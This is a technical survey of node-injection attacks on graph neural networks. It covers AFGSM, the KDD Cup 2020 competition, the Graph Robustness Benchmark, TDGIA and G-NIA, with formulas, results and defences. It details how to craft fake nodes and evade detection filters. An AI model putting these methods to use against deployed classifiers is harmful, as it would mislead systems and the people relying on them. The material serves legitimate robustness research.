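NIPA has to train a surrogate repeatedly, which is slow on large graphs. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) introduced the Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method (AFGSM), which replaces most of the search with a formula. Later papers on injection attacks have used AFGSM as a baseline.

AFGSM attacks one target at a time, using the two-layer linear GCN $\hat A^2 X W$ as its surrogate. It tries to reduce the target's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class. Let $w$ be the column of $W$ for the correct class minus the column for that wrong class. A word favours the correct class if its entry in $w$ is positive and the wrong class if it is negative.

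Suppose the attacker links a new node $u$ to the target $t$, and perhaps to some other nodes. Let $S$ be the set of all these neighbours of $u$, including $t$, and let $N_t$ contain the target and its existing neighbours. If the degrees of the existing nodes stay roughly the same, the target's margin changes by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_t}}\left[\;\sum_{i\in S}\frac{x_i\cdot w}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_i}} \;+\; \Bigl(\frac{1}{\tilde d_u}+\sum_{i\in S\cap N_t}\frac{1}{\tilde d_i}\Bigr)\, x_u\cdot w\right].$$

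Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$. The first sum is the effect of $u$'s neighbours' features, which reach the target through $u$ in two steps. The second part is the effect of $u$'s own features, which reach the target directly or through a neighbour that $u$ and the target share.

The bracket in front of $x_u \cdot w$ is always positive, so the best features to switch on are the words with negative entries in $w$. The signs don't depend on the links, so the attacker can work out the list of useful words once for each target. To make the injected nodes less conspicuous, AFGSM samples only as many words from the list as an average paper contains and avoids any pair of words that never occur together in a real paper.

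The links are almost as simple. Once $u$ has its features and a fixed number of links, every candidate neighbour $i$ contributes its own amount to the formula, regardless of which other candidates the attacker picks:

$$\frac{x_i\cdot w}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_i}} + \begin{cases} \dfrac{x_u\cdot w}{\tilde d_i} & \text{if } i \in N_t,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker calculates this number for every node and links $u$ to the nodes where it is lowest. Good choices are nodes whose features favour the wrong class, and neighbours of the target, especially if they have few links. AFGSM then adds $u$ to the graph and repeats the calculation for the next injected node.

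The paper ignores changes in existing nodes' degrees on the assumption that the graph is large. But the size of the error depends on how many links a node has, not on the size of the graph. A new link noticeably changes the weights around a node with two neighbours but hardly affects those around a node with a hundred. Updating the graph after each injected node keeps these errors from building up.

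### AFGSM's accuracy and running time

The experiments used 50 targets from each graph, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and thirty were chosen at random. For each target, the attacker could inject 10 nodes with 20 links in total. The victim then trained again on the altered graph, so this was a poisoning attack. The injected nodes had no labels, and the paper argues that attackers can rarely manipulate the labelled training data.

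For comparison, the researchers adapted several edge-editing attacks to change only the injected nodes. These included FGSM, which follows the gradient step by step much as Greedy does, and Meta-attack, which also accounts for how each change would affect the victim's training. The table gives the GCN's accuracy on the targets.

| Dataset | No attack | Random nodes | FGSM | AFGSM | AFGSM, surrogate retrained | Meta-attack |
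|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 92.8% | 86.8% | 25.6% | 30.4% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Citeseer | 89.2% | 77.2% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| DBLP | 88.0% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 21.6% | too slow |
| Pubmed | 90.4% | 84.8% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | too slow |

Meta-attack matched or beat AFGSM wherever it could run, and plain FGSM did more damage than AFGSM on three of the four graphs. Retraining the surrogate after each injected node removed most of the difference but required more computation.

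AFGSM's advantage was speed. The number of operations FGSM needs to add one link grows with the square of the number of nodes in the graph, while the number AFGSM needs to inject one node grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. On parts of DBLP with 1,000 to 15,000 papers, AFGSM's running time stayed fairly stable as the graph grew. Meta-attack took up to 3,000 times as long and could not handle more than 13,000 papers. On the same computer, with 128 GB of memory, FGSM failed on graphs of more than 30,000 nodes.

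The attack also worked on other kinds of model, though less well. On Cora, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 40.4% for GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. For DeepWalk, which uses only the links, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 58.0%. Linking the injected nodes to the target's neighbours instead of the target itself weakened the attack considerably.

On a sample of Reddit with about 149,000 posts, AFGSM lowered the GCN's accuracy from 86.0% to 57.2%, while adding random nodes had no effect. The attacker could add as many links as the target already had, and half that many nodes. It optimised only the links, because Reddit's features are preprocessed.

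On Reddit, Wang and colleagues did let the attacker choose the injected nodes' features, and accuracy dropped much more. When they attacked single posts, injecting nodes cut accuracy from 98% to 7%, while editing existing links cut it only to 95%. They attribute this to Reddit's continuous features, which give the attacker more freedom than yes-or-no features. If they are right, the practical threat depends on whether an attacker could produce real posts with such features.

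### Why the results are hard to compare

Greedy's headline results are much stronger than NIPA's, but the two attacks had very different tasks, as the table shows. The figures for links per target are averages calculated from the stated budgets.

| Attack | Targets | Injected nodes | Links per target | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Cora | 100 random nodes | about 68 | 7 | optimised | about 80% to below 10% |
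| NIPA, Cora-ML | about 2,250 unlabelled nodes | 28 | 0.07 | average plus noise | 85.4% to 79.0% |
| NIPA, Cora-ML | about 2,250 unlabelled nodes | 281 | 0.7 | average plus noise | 85.4% to 69.8% |
| AFGSM, Cora | 50 nodes, one at a time | 10 per target | 20 | optimised | 92.8% to 30.4% |

Greedy had roughly a hundred times as many links per target as NIPA did with 1% injected nodes, and it could also choose the features. Even with 10% injected nodes, NIPA had less than one link for each node whose accuracy was measured. Sun and colleagues also state that NIPA's injected nodes are present only during training, which would mean that all the damage came through the weights the victim learned.

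AFGSM had the most links per target but left accuracy higher than Greedy did. Its targets were all nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly, including ten of the most secure ones, and the victim model was retrained after the attack, so the result doesn't show that AFGSM is a weaker attack. None of the papers ran Greedy, NIPA and AFGSM under the same conditions. The closest to a direct comparison is between AFGSM and FGSM, which resembles Greedy, and those two did similar damage.

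Apart from the Reddit tests, the largest graph in any of these experiments was Pubmed, with 19,717 papers. The attacker could also link new nodes to any existing node without approval. Most importantly, the target models had no defenses and accepted every new node and link as genuine. Many teams first tried injection attacks on models built to resist them in the KDD Cup competition later in 2020.

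## The KDD Cup 2020 competition and the benchmark that followed

The KDD Cup is an annual data science contest held alongside the KDD conference. In one of its four tracks in 2020, teams designed injected nodes to damage other teams' models and built models to withstand other teams' injected nodes. Hundreds of teams entered. Their attacks did a lot of damage to an ordinary GCN but very little to the best submitted defences.

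### The graph and the rules

The organisers took the graph from AMiner, a database of academic papers. It has 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 citation links, according to *GIAAD*, a public release of the competition's data by THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University. Each paper has 100 features, computed from the words of its title, and belongs to one of 18 classes. The organisers published the labels of all papers except the 50,000 that served as targets.

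The rules were as follows:

- An attacker could inject up to 500 nodes, each with up to 100 links.
- Injected nodes could link to existing papers or to one another.
- No feature could exceed 2 in absolute value.
- Attackers could see the graph and the published labels, but not the other teams' models.
- The attack took place after training, so it was an evasion attack.

The budget of 500 injected nodes was less than 0.1% of the number of papers in the graph, and their 50,000 links were just enough to reach each target once. The average paper already had almost nine links. A GCN also gives less weight to neighbors with many links, so an injected node with 100 links has a weight of only about 0.03 on a target with nine real links, a third of the weight of the target's own features.

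An attacker could make up for this with large features. According to Zou and colleagues, the real features run from −1.74 to 1.63, so the cap of 2 allowed values that no real paper had. Attackers submitted the feature values directly, without having to write a title that would produce them.

### How the scoring worked

An attack that defeats only the weakest models is not very useful, so the scoring gave priority to the strongest opponents. Zou and colleagues ran each attack against 12 defences, sorted the resulting accuracies from highest to lowest, and computed

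$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i\, s_i, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_{12},$$

using the competition's weights of 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A lower score means a better attack. The three defences that best withstand an attack make up 54% of its score, and the three that do worst make up only 6%.

The evaluation code in *GIAAD* uses a simpler rule. It scores an attack by the average accuracy of the three defences that do best against it, and a defence by its average accuracy under the three attacks that reduce its accuracy most. Both rules favour attacks that work on every model, since a single well-protected model can worsen an attack's score considerably.

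### What the attackers did

Most teams first chose the links and then optimised the features. The most common method gave each target the same number of links. This ignores that some papers are much easier to flip than others, but it avoids searching through millions of possible links.

Pham, Pham and Dang (2020), in *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, describe a typical entry. They linked the injected nodes at random, then kept the links fixed and used gradients to set the features. This cut the accuracy of their surrogate, a two-layer GCN, from 60% to 30%.

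The winning team, SPEIT, worked in a similar way. The code of the Graph Robustness Benchmark, GRB for short, includes a version of SPEIT's attack with three ways of placing the links:

- **Random:** each injected node links to randomly chosen targets until it reaches its limit.
- **Random with internal links:** the attack goes through the list of targets and links each one to a random injected node that still has room. If the injected nodes have links to spare at the end, they link to one another.
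- **Two layers:** nine tenths of the injected nodes link to targets, using up to 90% of their allowed links. The remaining tenth link only to those injected nodes and so influence the targets from two steps away.

Under the competition's limits, the two-layer version would have 450 nodes with up to 90 target links each, enough to reach 40,500 of the 50,000 targets. The other 50 nodes would not link to any real paper. Internal links therefore use up budget that the attacker could have used to reach more targets.

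After placing the links, the attack adjusts the features in a loop. At each step, it runs the surrogate on the enlarged graph, measures how far the predictions on the targets have moved from the original ones, and follows the gradient to increase that difference. It then clips any feature that exceeds the allowed range.

### What the defenders did

Many defences checked for injected nodes before making predictions. THUDM gives the examples of removing nodes with a feature above 0.4 in absolute value or more than 90 links. Such filters can work because an attacker with a fixed number of injected nodes wants to use all 100 links and the largest features the rules permit, and either choice makes the nodes detectable. If a filter removes all 500 injected nodes, it restores the original graph, and the attack has no effect on that defence.

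A limit of 0.4 is well inside the range of the real features, so this filter would also remove some real papers unless the defender already knew which ones were real. An attacker who knows about the limit on links loses fairly little by staying within it, since 500 nodes with 88 links each can still reach 44,000 of the targets.

Other defences left the injected nodes in place and tried to limit their influence. Some normalised the features, which reduces the advantage of very large values. Others used only a sample of each node's neighbours, so an injected neighbour was not always included. Pham and colleagues filtered and normalised the features, trained several GCNs, and kept those that did best against the team's own attack. The resulting model had 68% accuracy on validation data, and 89% of its predictions for the targets stayed the same when the team added its injected nodes. Because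 the model was selected using that attack, it may do worse against others.

Teams also chose different kinds of GNN. SPEIT used TAGCN, which combines several distances in each layer:

$$H' = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^{k} H W_k\right).$$

Each distance $k$ has its own weight matrix $W_k$. In the first layer, the term for $k=0$ contains only the node's own features, which an injection attack cannot change. The model can therefore learn to give these features more weight than the neighbours' features. A GCN uses one weight matrix for both, so it cannot weight them separately.

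Some other top defences used a GCN with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's numbers. Zou and colleagues found this model much more robust than the plain GCN. They also argue that models that combine information over many steps are less sensitive to a small change near the target, because each prediction depends on a larger part of the graph.

### The results

After the competition, Zou and colleagues tested the 28 best attacks against the 12 best defences. Without an attack, the defences had a weighted accuracy of 68.57%. The table shows the five most damaging entries and SPEIT's.

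| Attack | Average of all 12 defences | Average of the best 3 | Weighted accuracy | Drop in weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.54% | 70.02% | 68.57% | |
| u1234 | 61.18% | 67.95% | 64.87% | 3.70 points |
| ntt | 60.21% | 68.80% | 66.27% | 2.30 points |
| simong | 60.02% | 68.59% | 66.29% | 2.28 points |
| dafts | 63.91% | 68.50% | 67.02% | 1.55 points |
| advers | 63.44% | 68.85% | 67.09% | 1.48 points |
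| speit | 61.97% | 69.49% | 67.32% | 1.25 points |

Most of the top attacks lowered the accuracy of an undefended GCN from 68.37% to below 35%, but reduced the weighted accuracy of the defences by less than four points. Results on an undefended GCN, like those for Greedy and AFGSM, can therefore greatly exaggerate the damage an attack would do to a defended model.

Without an attack, the top three defences averaged 70.02% accuracy, slightly more than the undefended GCN. All 12 defences averaged 65.54%, so some of the other teams may have lost accuracy by making their models more robust.

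The weights considerably changed the order of the attacks. The simong entry lowered the plain average by 5.5 points, and u1234 lowered it by 4.4. But simong did more of its damage to defences that were already doing badly, so its weighted drop was much smaller.

Of the 28 attacks, 19 lowered the weighted accuracy by 1.02 to 1.34 points, an oddly narrow range for so many separate entries. This may be because the same filters removed most of their injected nodes and the drop came from a few models without such filters.

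The competitors' main difficulty may have been that they didn't know how the defences filtered nodes. Zou and colleagues did know, and they tested two simple methods with at most 88 links per node. AFGSM lowered the weighted accuracy by 3.83 points, slightly more than any entry in the competition, and FGSM with random links lowered it by 3.53 points. TDGIA, their own attack from 2021, lowered it by 8.08 points under the same limit.

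### Why SPEIT won without the strongest attack

insideHPC's *KDD 2020 Recognizes Winning Teams of 24th Annual KDD Cup* (2020) lists SPEIT first, ADVERSARIES second and DaftStone third. None of the three had one of the three most damaging attacks in the later test, where SPEIT's came ninth.

The likely reason is that the ranking covered both attack and defence. Two other tracks awarded separate prizes for separate tasks, but this track had a single ranking. SPEIT's model was among the 12 best defences, so the team did not need the strongest attack to win.

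SPEIT's attack may also have been better than its result suggests. The team later published its code, and when Zou and colleagues ran it, again limiting each injected node to 88 links, the weighted accuracy fell by 2.44 points instead of 1.25. If the original entry used more than 90 links per node, the filters could account for much of the difference, although the published code may differ from the entry in other ways.

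On other graphs, SPEIT's attack did about as much damage as FGSM with random links. Zou and colleagues tested both on seven kinds of GNN that had also appeared among the top defences. On ogbn-arxiv, each attack lowered the weighted accuracy from 71.3% by 2.7 points. On Reddit, where it started at 95.6%, SPEIT's attack lowered it by 1.6 points and FGSM by 1.8. Posts in the Reddit graph have about a hundred links on average, and the budget allowed less than one injected link per target, so a small effect is unsurprising.

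### The memorisation flaw

The main criticism of the competition is that the defenders could see the test papers' features and links during training, though not their labels. Zheng and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a defender could therefore memorise the real nodes and treat all others as injected.

Such a defence would be easy to build. The defender stores a copy of the original graph and, at test time, deletes every node that is not in the copy. This restores the original graph, so every prediction stays the same whatever the attack. The defence would get a perfect robustness score, but we would learn nothing about how to recognise a fake paper.

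Not all of the best defences seem to have restored the original graph. If the three most accurate had done so, their average accuracy would have stayed at 70.02% under every attack, but it fell to 67.95% under u1234. Some teams may still have partly exploited the flaw, for example by applying their filters only to unfamiliar nodes.

A defender can realistically know which nodes are old. A social network, for example, records when each account opened and could ignore links from recent ones. But it also has to classify the accounts of real people who have just joined, which are as unfamiliar as the fake ones. The competition included no new real nodes, so defenders never had to distinguish them from injected ones.

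### How the Graph Robustness Benchmark changed the rules

The Graph Robustness Benchmark (2021) was partly a response to this flaw. Its first author, Qinkai Zheng, had been on the SPEIT team, and its co-author Xu Zou had helped create the competition's dataset.

The benchmark uses the inductive setting, so the training graph does not contain the test nodes. Real test nodes and injected nodes are both new at test time, so a defender can no longer tell them apart by checking against a stored copy of the training graph. As in the competition, attacks come after training, and neither attackers nor defenders know which methods the other side uses.

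The benchmark also controls how well connected the targets are, because attacks can more easily change a model's predictions for nodes with few links. Zheng and colleagues sort the nodes by their number of links and set aside the lowest and highest 5%. They divide the rest into three groups of equal size and draw test nodes from each to make test sets that are easy, medium and hard for the attacker. A fourth setting combines all three. The separate sets show whether an attack succeeds only on poorly connected nodes.

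The benchmark uses five graphs, ranging in size from a version of Cora to the competition's AMiner graph, and rescales their features to lie between −1 and 1. In Zheng and colleagues' example for the easy test set on Cora, the attacker injects up to 20 nodes with up to 20 links each, and the features must stay between −0.9 and 0.9. That allows up to 400 links for about 270 targets, or about 1.5 per target, compared with one per target in the competition. But the attacker can no longer use features outside the range of the real ones.

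Many attacks run against many defences, as in the competition, and the strongest opponents again count most. When the benchmark ranks an attack, it gives the defence in position $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2},$$

where position 1 is the defence with the highest accuracy under that attack. With ten defences, that one alone makes up about 65% of the score, compared with 24% for the top defence in the competition. To rank a defence, the benchmark reverses the order and gives the most weight to the attack that hurts it most.

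### Layer normalisation and adversarial training

Zheng and colleagues adapted two general methods, layer normalisation and adversarial training, as defences that could be added to almost any GNN. They found that both generally made the models more robust to injected nodes.

Layer normalisation takes the numbers that represent one node, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

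$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{s} + b.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are learned in training and are the same for every node, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Before the model applies $g$ and $b$, every node's vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d is the number of entries. An attacker can still choose the direction of an injected node's features, but gains nothing by making them larger.

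Suppose the model in the earlier two-coordinate example normalises the features, without $g$ and $b$, before averaging them. The target and its neighbours all become (1, −1), while the injected node (−2, 2) and the more extreme node (−7, 7) both become (−1, 1). Flipping the target with two neighbours now takes three injected nodes instead of one. Flipping the target with twenty neighbours takes 21, whereas a single node at (−7, 7) was enough before.

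If the model averages the neighbours' vectors before normalising, a very large injected vector can dominate the average, and normalising the result cannot remove its influence.

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning. Each round has three steps:

1. Inject nodes into the training graph.
2. Adjust their features to increase the model's loss.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce its loss on the attacked graph.

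Written as one problem, this is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{X_I}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(G'),\, y\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The model learns to classify real nodes correctly even when some of their neighbours are misleading. It takes longer to train because each round includes an attack, and it may be less well prepared for attacks that place their links differently.

Because neither method tries to identify the injected nodes, both are harder to evade than a limit of 90 links, which an attacker can get around by using 88.

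### The state of the leaderboard

The benchmark's team published its results on leaderboards, along with the trained models and the injected nodes, so that others could reproduce the results. Researchers could submit new attacks and defences through an online form, and the team promised to check them within a week.

The project seems to have fallen behind the field. Its repository has no news after November 2021, and as of December 2024 its code had last changed in November 2023. The leaderboards are therefore useful for comparing methods from 2021, but a high rank is weak evidence that a defence would withstand current attacks.

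More recent comparisons test a wider range of models and attacks. The code of *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* covers ten datasets and includes language models as well as GNNs. Most of its attacks edit existing links or node text, but only one, WTGIA, injects nodes.

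## Choosing where to connect and which features to give, 2021

Most teams in the KDD Cup competition spread their links evenly over the targets and relied on the features to cause misclassifications. Two attacks from 2021 place links more selectively. The Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack (TDGIA) of Zou and colleagues aims to lower a model's overall accuracy by linking to the nodes whose predicted labels are easiest to change. The Generalizable Node Injection Attack (G-NIA) is designed to change the predicted label of one given target with one injected node and one link.

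### Which models an injected node can affect

Before designing TDGIA, Zou and colleagues proved a lemma that any model meeting two conditions is vulnerable to node injection, meaning that there is some graph in which adding nodes changes the class the model predicts for an existing node. The first condition is that the model is permutation invariant, so its predictions don't depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. The second is that its predictions depend on the links, so they differ for some pair of graphs with the same features but different links.

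A small case shows why. Suppose a model puts node $v$ in class A if $v$ has a link to node $u$, and in class B if it has none. Now consider a graph of three nodes: $v$, $u$ and an exact copy of $u$, where $v$ links to $u$ but not to the copy. An attacker could have produced this graph in two ways:

- by starting with $v$ linked to $u$ and injecting the copy without any links
- by starting with $v$ and the unlinked copy, and injecting $u$ with a link to $v$

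If injection never changed a prediction, the first route would put $v$ in class A and the second would put it in class B. It can't be in both, so one of the injections must have changed its predicted class. The proof needs permutation invariance because the two routes list the nodes in different orders.

The general proof works the same way but duplicates every node except $v$. The attacker therefore injects $N-1$ nodes and almost doubles the graph, so we can't infer from the lemma what 500 injected nodes can do to a graph of 600,000. The lemma also assumes that new links can run in both directions, so it doesn't contradict the immunity of models that use only outgoing links.

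### Scoring the targets

An injected node's effect on a target depends on its features and on the weight the model gives them. TDGIA chooses the links before the features, so it looks for targets on which a new neighbour would have a large weight.

Let $d_v$ be the target's number of links and $d$ the limit on links per injected node. If the injected node uses its full allowance, its weight on the target is about $1/\sqrt{d_v d}$ in a GCN and $1/d_v$ in a model that takes the plain average. The attacker doesn't know which kind of model the target is, so TDGIA combines the two:

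$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}.$$

Zou and colleagues set $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.1$. With a limit of 100 links, a target with one link scores 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, and a target with 100 links scores 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01.

The version of TDGIA in GRB swaps the two weights, which raises the first score to about 0.91 and leaves the second at 0.01. This doesn't change the order of the targets. Both terms fall as a target gains links, so any positive weights rank the targets from least to most connected.

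The weights only make a difference because TDGIA multiplies $\lambda_v$ by a second factor:

$$\mu_v = (\alpha\, p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v, \qquad \alpha = 0.33.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate currently assigns to the target's original predicted class. The factor is 1 when $p_v = 1$ and falls to 0.67 as $p_v$ approaches 0, meaning the attack has flipped the target's classification.

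That is a fairly weak penalty. If an injected node flips a target that had one link, the target then has two links and its score falls from 0.19 to about 0.08. An untouched target with four links scores at most 0.07, so TDGIA would connect another injected node to the flipped target first. Some of this repetition may be useful, because a different model may still correctly classify a target that the surrogate only just gets wrong.

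Zou and colleagues derived the score for a single layer and extended the argument to several layers by assuming that an injected node changes the weights only slightly. This assumption is doubtful for the highest-scoring targets. Under plain averaging, a new neighbour of a node with one link receives a third of the total weight.

### A loss that stops once a target has flipped

With the links in place, the attacker optimises the features. The obvious choice is to minimise $\ln p_v$, the training loss with its sign reversed. Its derivative with respect to $p_v$ is $1/p_v$, which goes to infinity as $p_v$ approaches zero. Zou and colleagues warn that these exploding gradients can make the optimisation unstable, and they use a different loss:

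$$\mathcal{L}_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\; 0)^2, \qquad r = 4.$$

Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%, this loss and its gradient are both zero. The square makes the gradient shrink smoothly to zero.

However, the gradients with respect to the features need not explode even under the plain loss. The features affect $p_v$ through the model's scores before the softmax, and the slope of the softmax is $p_v(1-p_v)$, which becomes very small as $p_v$ approaches zero. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss, $1/p_v$, gives $1-p_v$, which never exceeds 1. The table compares the two losses by both measures.

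| $p_v$ | Plain loss, slope in $p_v$ | Plain loss, slope in the score | New loss, slope in $p_v$ | New loss, slope in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 8.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 13.2 | 3.31 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 33.9 | 3.06 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.98 | 8.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The score columns show another problem with the plain loss. It gives the most weight to targets that have already flipped, and that weight never drops to zero. An injected node with 100 links has one set of features for all its targets, so tuning those features to flipped targets makes them less effective against the rest. The new loss gives the most weight to targets still close to the boundary.

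### Keeping the features in range

Each feature must also stay within the permitted range. Many attacks clip a feature to the nearest limit when it goes outside it. But small changes to a clipped feature have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck at the limit.

TDGIA instead lets the optimiser change an unrestricted number $x$ and calculates the feature from it:

$$\text{feature} = \frac{\max + \min}{2} + \frac{\max - \min}{2}\,\sin x.$$

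Since the sine lies between −1 and 1, the feature can't leave the range. If $x$ goes past the point where the sine peaks, the feature moves back from the limit.

Zou and colleagues used a range of −1 to 1 on the competition graph, half the range the competition had allowed, so TDGIA had less freedom than the entries they compared it with.

### The whole attack

TDGIA adds its nodes in batches. Each batch changes which targets the surrogate still classifies correctly and how many links they have, so scores calculated at the start would soon be out of date. AFGSM updates the graph after every single node, but this takes too long with hundreds of injected nodes on a large graph. The steps are as follows:

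1. Train a surrogate and record the class it predicts for each target, to use in place of the true label.
2. Run the surrogate on the current graph and calculate $\mu_v$ for every target.
3. Take a fifth of the injected nodes and link them to the targets with the highest scores.
4. Give these nodes random features and adjust them for 2,000 steps to lower the average loss over all targets.
5. Add the nodes to the graph and return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

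On the competition graph, the attack injects 500 nodes with 88 links each, in batches of 100, so each batch reaches 8,800 of the 50,000 targets. A poorly connected target can receive a new link in several batches, and many well-connected targets receive none. The GRB code also divides each injected node's links among the predicted classes, so no node attacks only one class.

The attack scales to large graphs because it does not need to search over combinations of links. Its five batches of 2,000 steps require 10,000 passes through the surrogate, the same number Zou and colleagues used to train it.

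### Damage on three large graphs

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA against the 12 best defences from the competition, and against seven kinds of GNN on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit. The accuracy in the table is weighted towards the strongest defences.

| Dataset | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA | Drop under AFGSM | Drop under TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup | 68.57% | 64.74% | 60.49% | 3.83 points | 8.08 points |
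| ogbn-arxiv | 71.34% | 66.96% | 58.53% | 4.38 points | 12.81 points |
| Reddit | 95.62% | 93.61% | 88.14% | 2.01 points | 7.48 points |

TDGIA lowers accuracy on the competition graph by more than twice as much as the best entry, u1234. On ogbn-arxiv, it removes most of the benefit of using the links, since an MLP that ignores them reaches about 55.5%. Even the three models that did best against the attack averaged only 59.2%, so none of the seven kinds of GNN offered much protection.

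The result on Reddit is more surprising because its posts have so many real links. TDGIA probably did most of its damage to the minority of posts with few links.

With 2,000 injected nodes instead of 500, the accuracy of several models fell below 10%. Zou and colleagues point out that 2,000 is still under 5% of the number of targets. But those nodes could add up to 200,000 links to the 1.16 million already in ogbn-arxiv.

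### Links matter more than the loss

Much of TDGIA's advantage comes from how it chooses links. On the competition graph, this method almost doubled the drop in weighted accuracy compared with giving every target the same number of links.

The new loss helped less. When Zou and colleagues added their smoother optimisation to the older attacks, the drop rose from 3.53 to 4.14 points for FGSM and from 3.83 to 4.09 for AFGSM. They did not report testing the batches alone.

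If choosing poorly connected targets is so effective, TDGIA should lose much of its advantage when it can't choose them. In July 2026, Lan and Yuan tested it with one injected node and one link for each target. On Cora, TDGIA raised a GCN's error rate only from 19.8% to 28.6%, while PGD, a standard gradient attack, raised it to 48.0%. The comparison may be uneven, because Lan and Yuan describe PGD as using the target model's own gradients. On Pubmed, TDGIA raised the error rate from 23.7% to 70.0%, slightly above PGD's 69.2%, but a random node also raised it to 62.8%.

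Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, tested TDGIA with more injected nodes but fewer links per node, limited to the graph's average. They gave the surrogate the same design as the target model. With 5% injected nodes, accuracy averaged over three undefended models was 89.9% on Cora and 90.0% on ogbn-arxiv. These figures are higher than such models normally reach without an attack, so they probably count only nodes the models had classified correctly beforehand. TDGIA had almost no effect on homophily defenders, which remove or down-weight links between dissimilar nodes.

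### Why a GCN is the best surrogate

TDGIA never queries the target model, so its success depends on whether an attack on the surrogate transfers. Zou and colleagues tried seven surrogates against the competition's defences:

| Surrogate | Drop in weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| GCN with layer normalisation | 8.08 points |
| APPNP | 6.81 points |
| GIN | 6.42 points |
| RobustGCN | 6.04 points |
| SGCN | 5.69 points |
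| TAGCN | 5.67 points |
| GraphSAGE | 4.87 points |

Even the attack built on the worst surrogate did more damage than any competition entry. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GCN works best as a surrogate because most other GNNs derive from it. Another possible reason is that some of the top defences were GCNs with layer normalisation, so the surrogate was unusually similar to them.

The competition is the stronger test of transfer, because other teams designed and trained the defences. For ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, Zou and colleagues' published code trains two copies of each model from different random starting points, builds the attack on one and evaluates it on the other. One of the seven target models therefore differed from the surrogate only in its random starting point, and all seven were trained on the same data as the surrogate. A real attacker may know less about the victim's training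 data.

### One injected node and one link

An attacker targeting a particular node can't skip it when its predicted label is hard to change, as TDGIA's attacker can. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the attacker may add only one node with one link, after the model has been trained.

The first method, OPTI, optimises each attack directly. For each target, it treats the new node's features and link as unknowns and follows the gradient to reduce the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong one. This shows roughly how much damage a single node can do, but OPTI starts from scratch for every target. Attacking one post in the Reddit data took 1.17 seconds, and attacking all the test posts took 39 minutes.

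G-NIA replaces the repeated optimisation with a neural network that learns to produce the injected node directly. It works in two stages:

1. The first part of the network takes the target's internal representation in the attacked model, along with information about its current class and the most likely wrong class. From these, it generates the new node's features.
2. The second part takes those features into account and scores the possible neighbours, which are the target and the nodes directly linked to it. The injected node then links to the one with the highest score.

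Training adjusts the generator's weights to make its attacks on nodes from the training set more damaging. The trained generator can then attack a new target in 0.0025 seconds, nearly 500 times faster than direct optimisation, and all the test posts in about five seconds. These times exclude training, so the generator only saves time for an attacker with many targets.

### Learning to make yes-or-no choices

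The network has to learn from gradients, but it chooses the neighbour with the highest score, and a slight change in the scores usually doesn't change that choice. The gradient is therefore zero. Features that record whether a word is present cause the same problem.

Tao and colleagues use a method called Gumbel-Top-$k$, which replaces the abrupt choice with a softer one during training. If option $i$ has score $z_i$, its share of the choice is

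$$\frac{\exp\bigl((z_i + \epsilon g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((z_j + \epsilon g_j)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature brings the result close to a firm decision. For example, without noise, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero at 0.25. To pick $k$ words, the method repeats the calculation $k$ times and leaves out the words it has already picked.

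The noise makes the network try options that don't yet have the highest score. Its strength $\epsilon$ decays during training, so the network explores less as it improves. During the actual attack, G-NIA rounds the result to a definite set of links and words.

### Results for a single target

The experiments used Citeseer and samples of Reddit and ogbn-products, a network of Amazon products that customers buy together. The graphs had from about 2,000 to 10,500 nodes each. The table gives the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified, including those it got wrong before the attack.

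| Dataset | Features | No attack | Random node | AFGSM | Direct optimisation | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | continuous | 8.2% | 11.3% | 68.6% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ogbn-products | continuous | 21.0% | 27.7% | 85.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Citeseer | yes or no | 22.0% | 24.1% | 84.6% | 87.0% | 85.6% |

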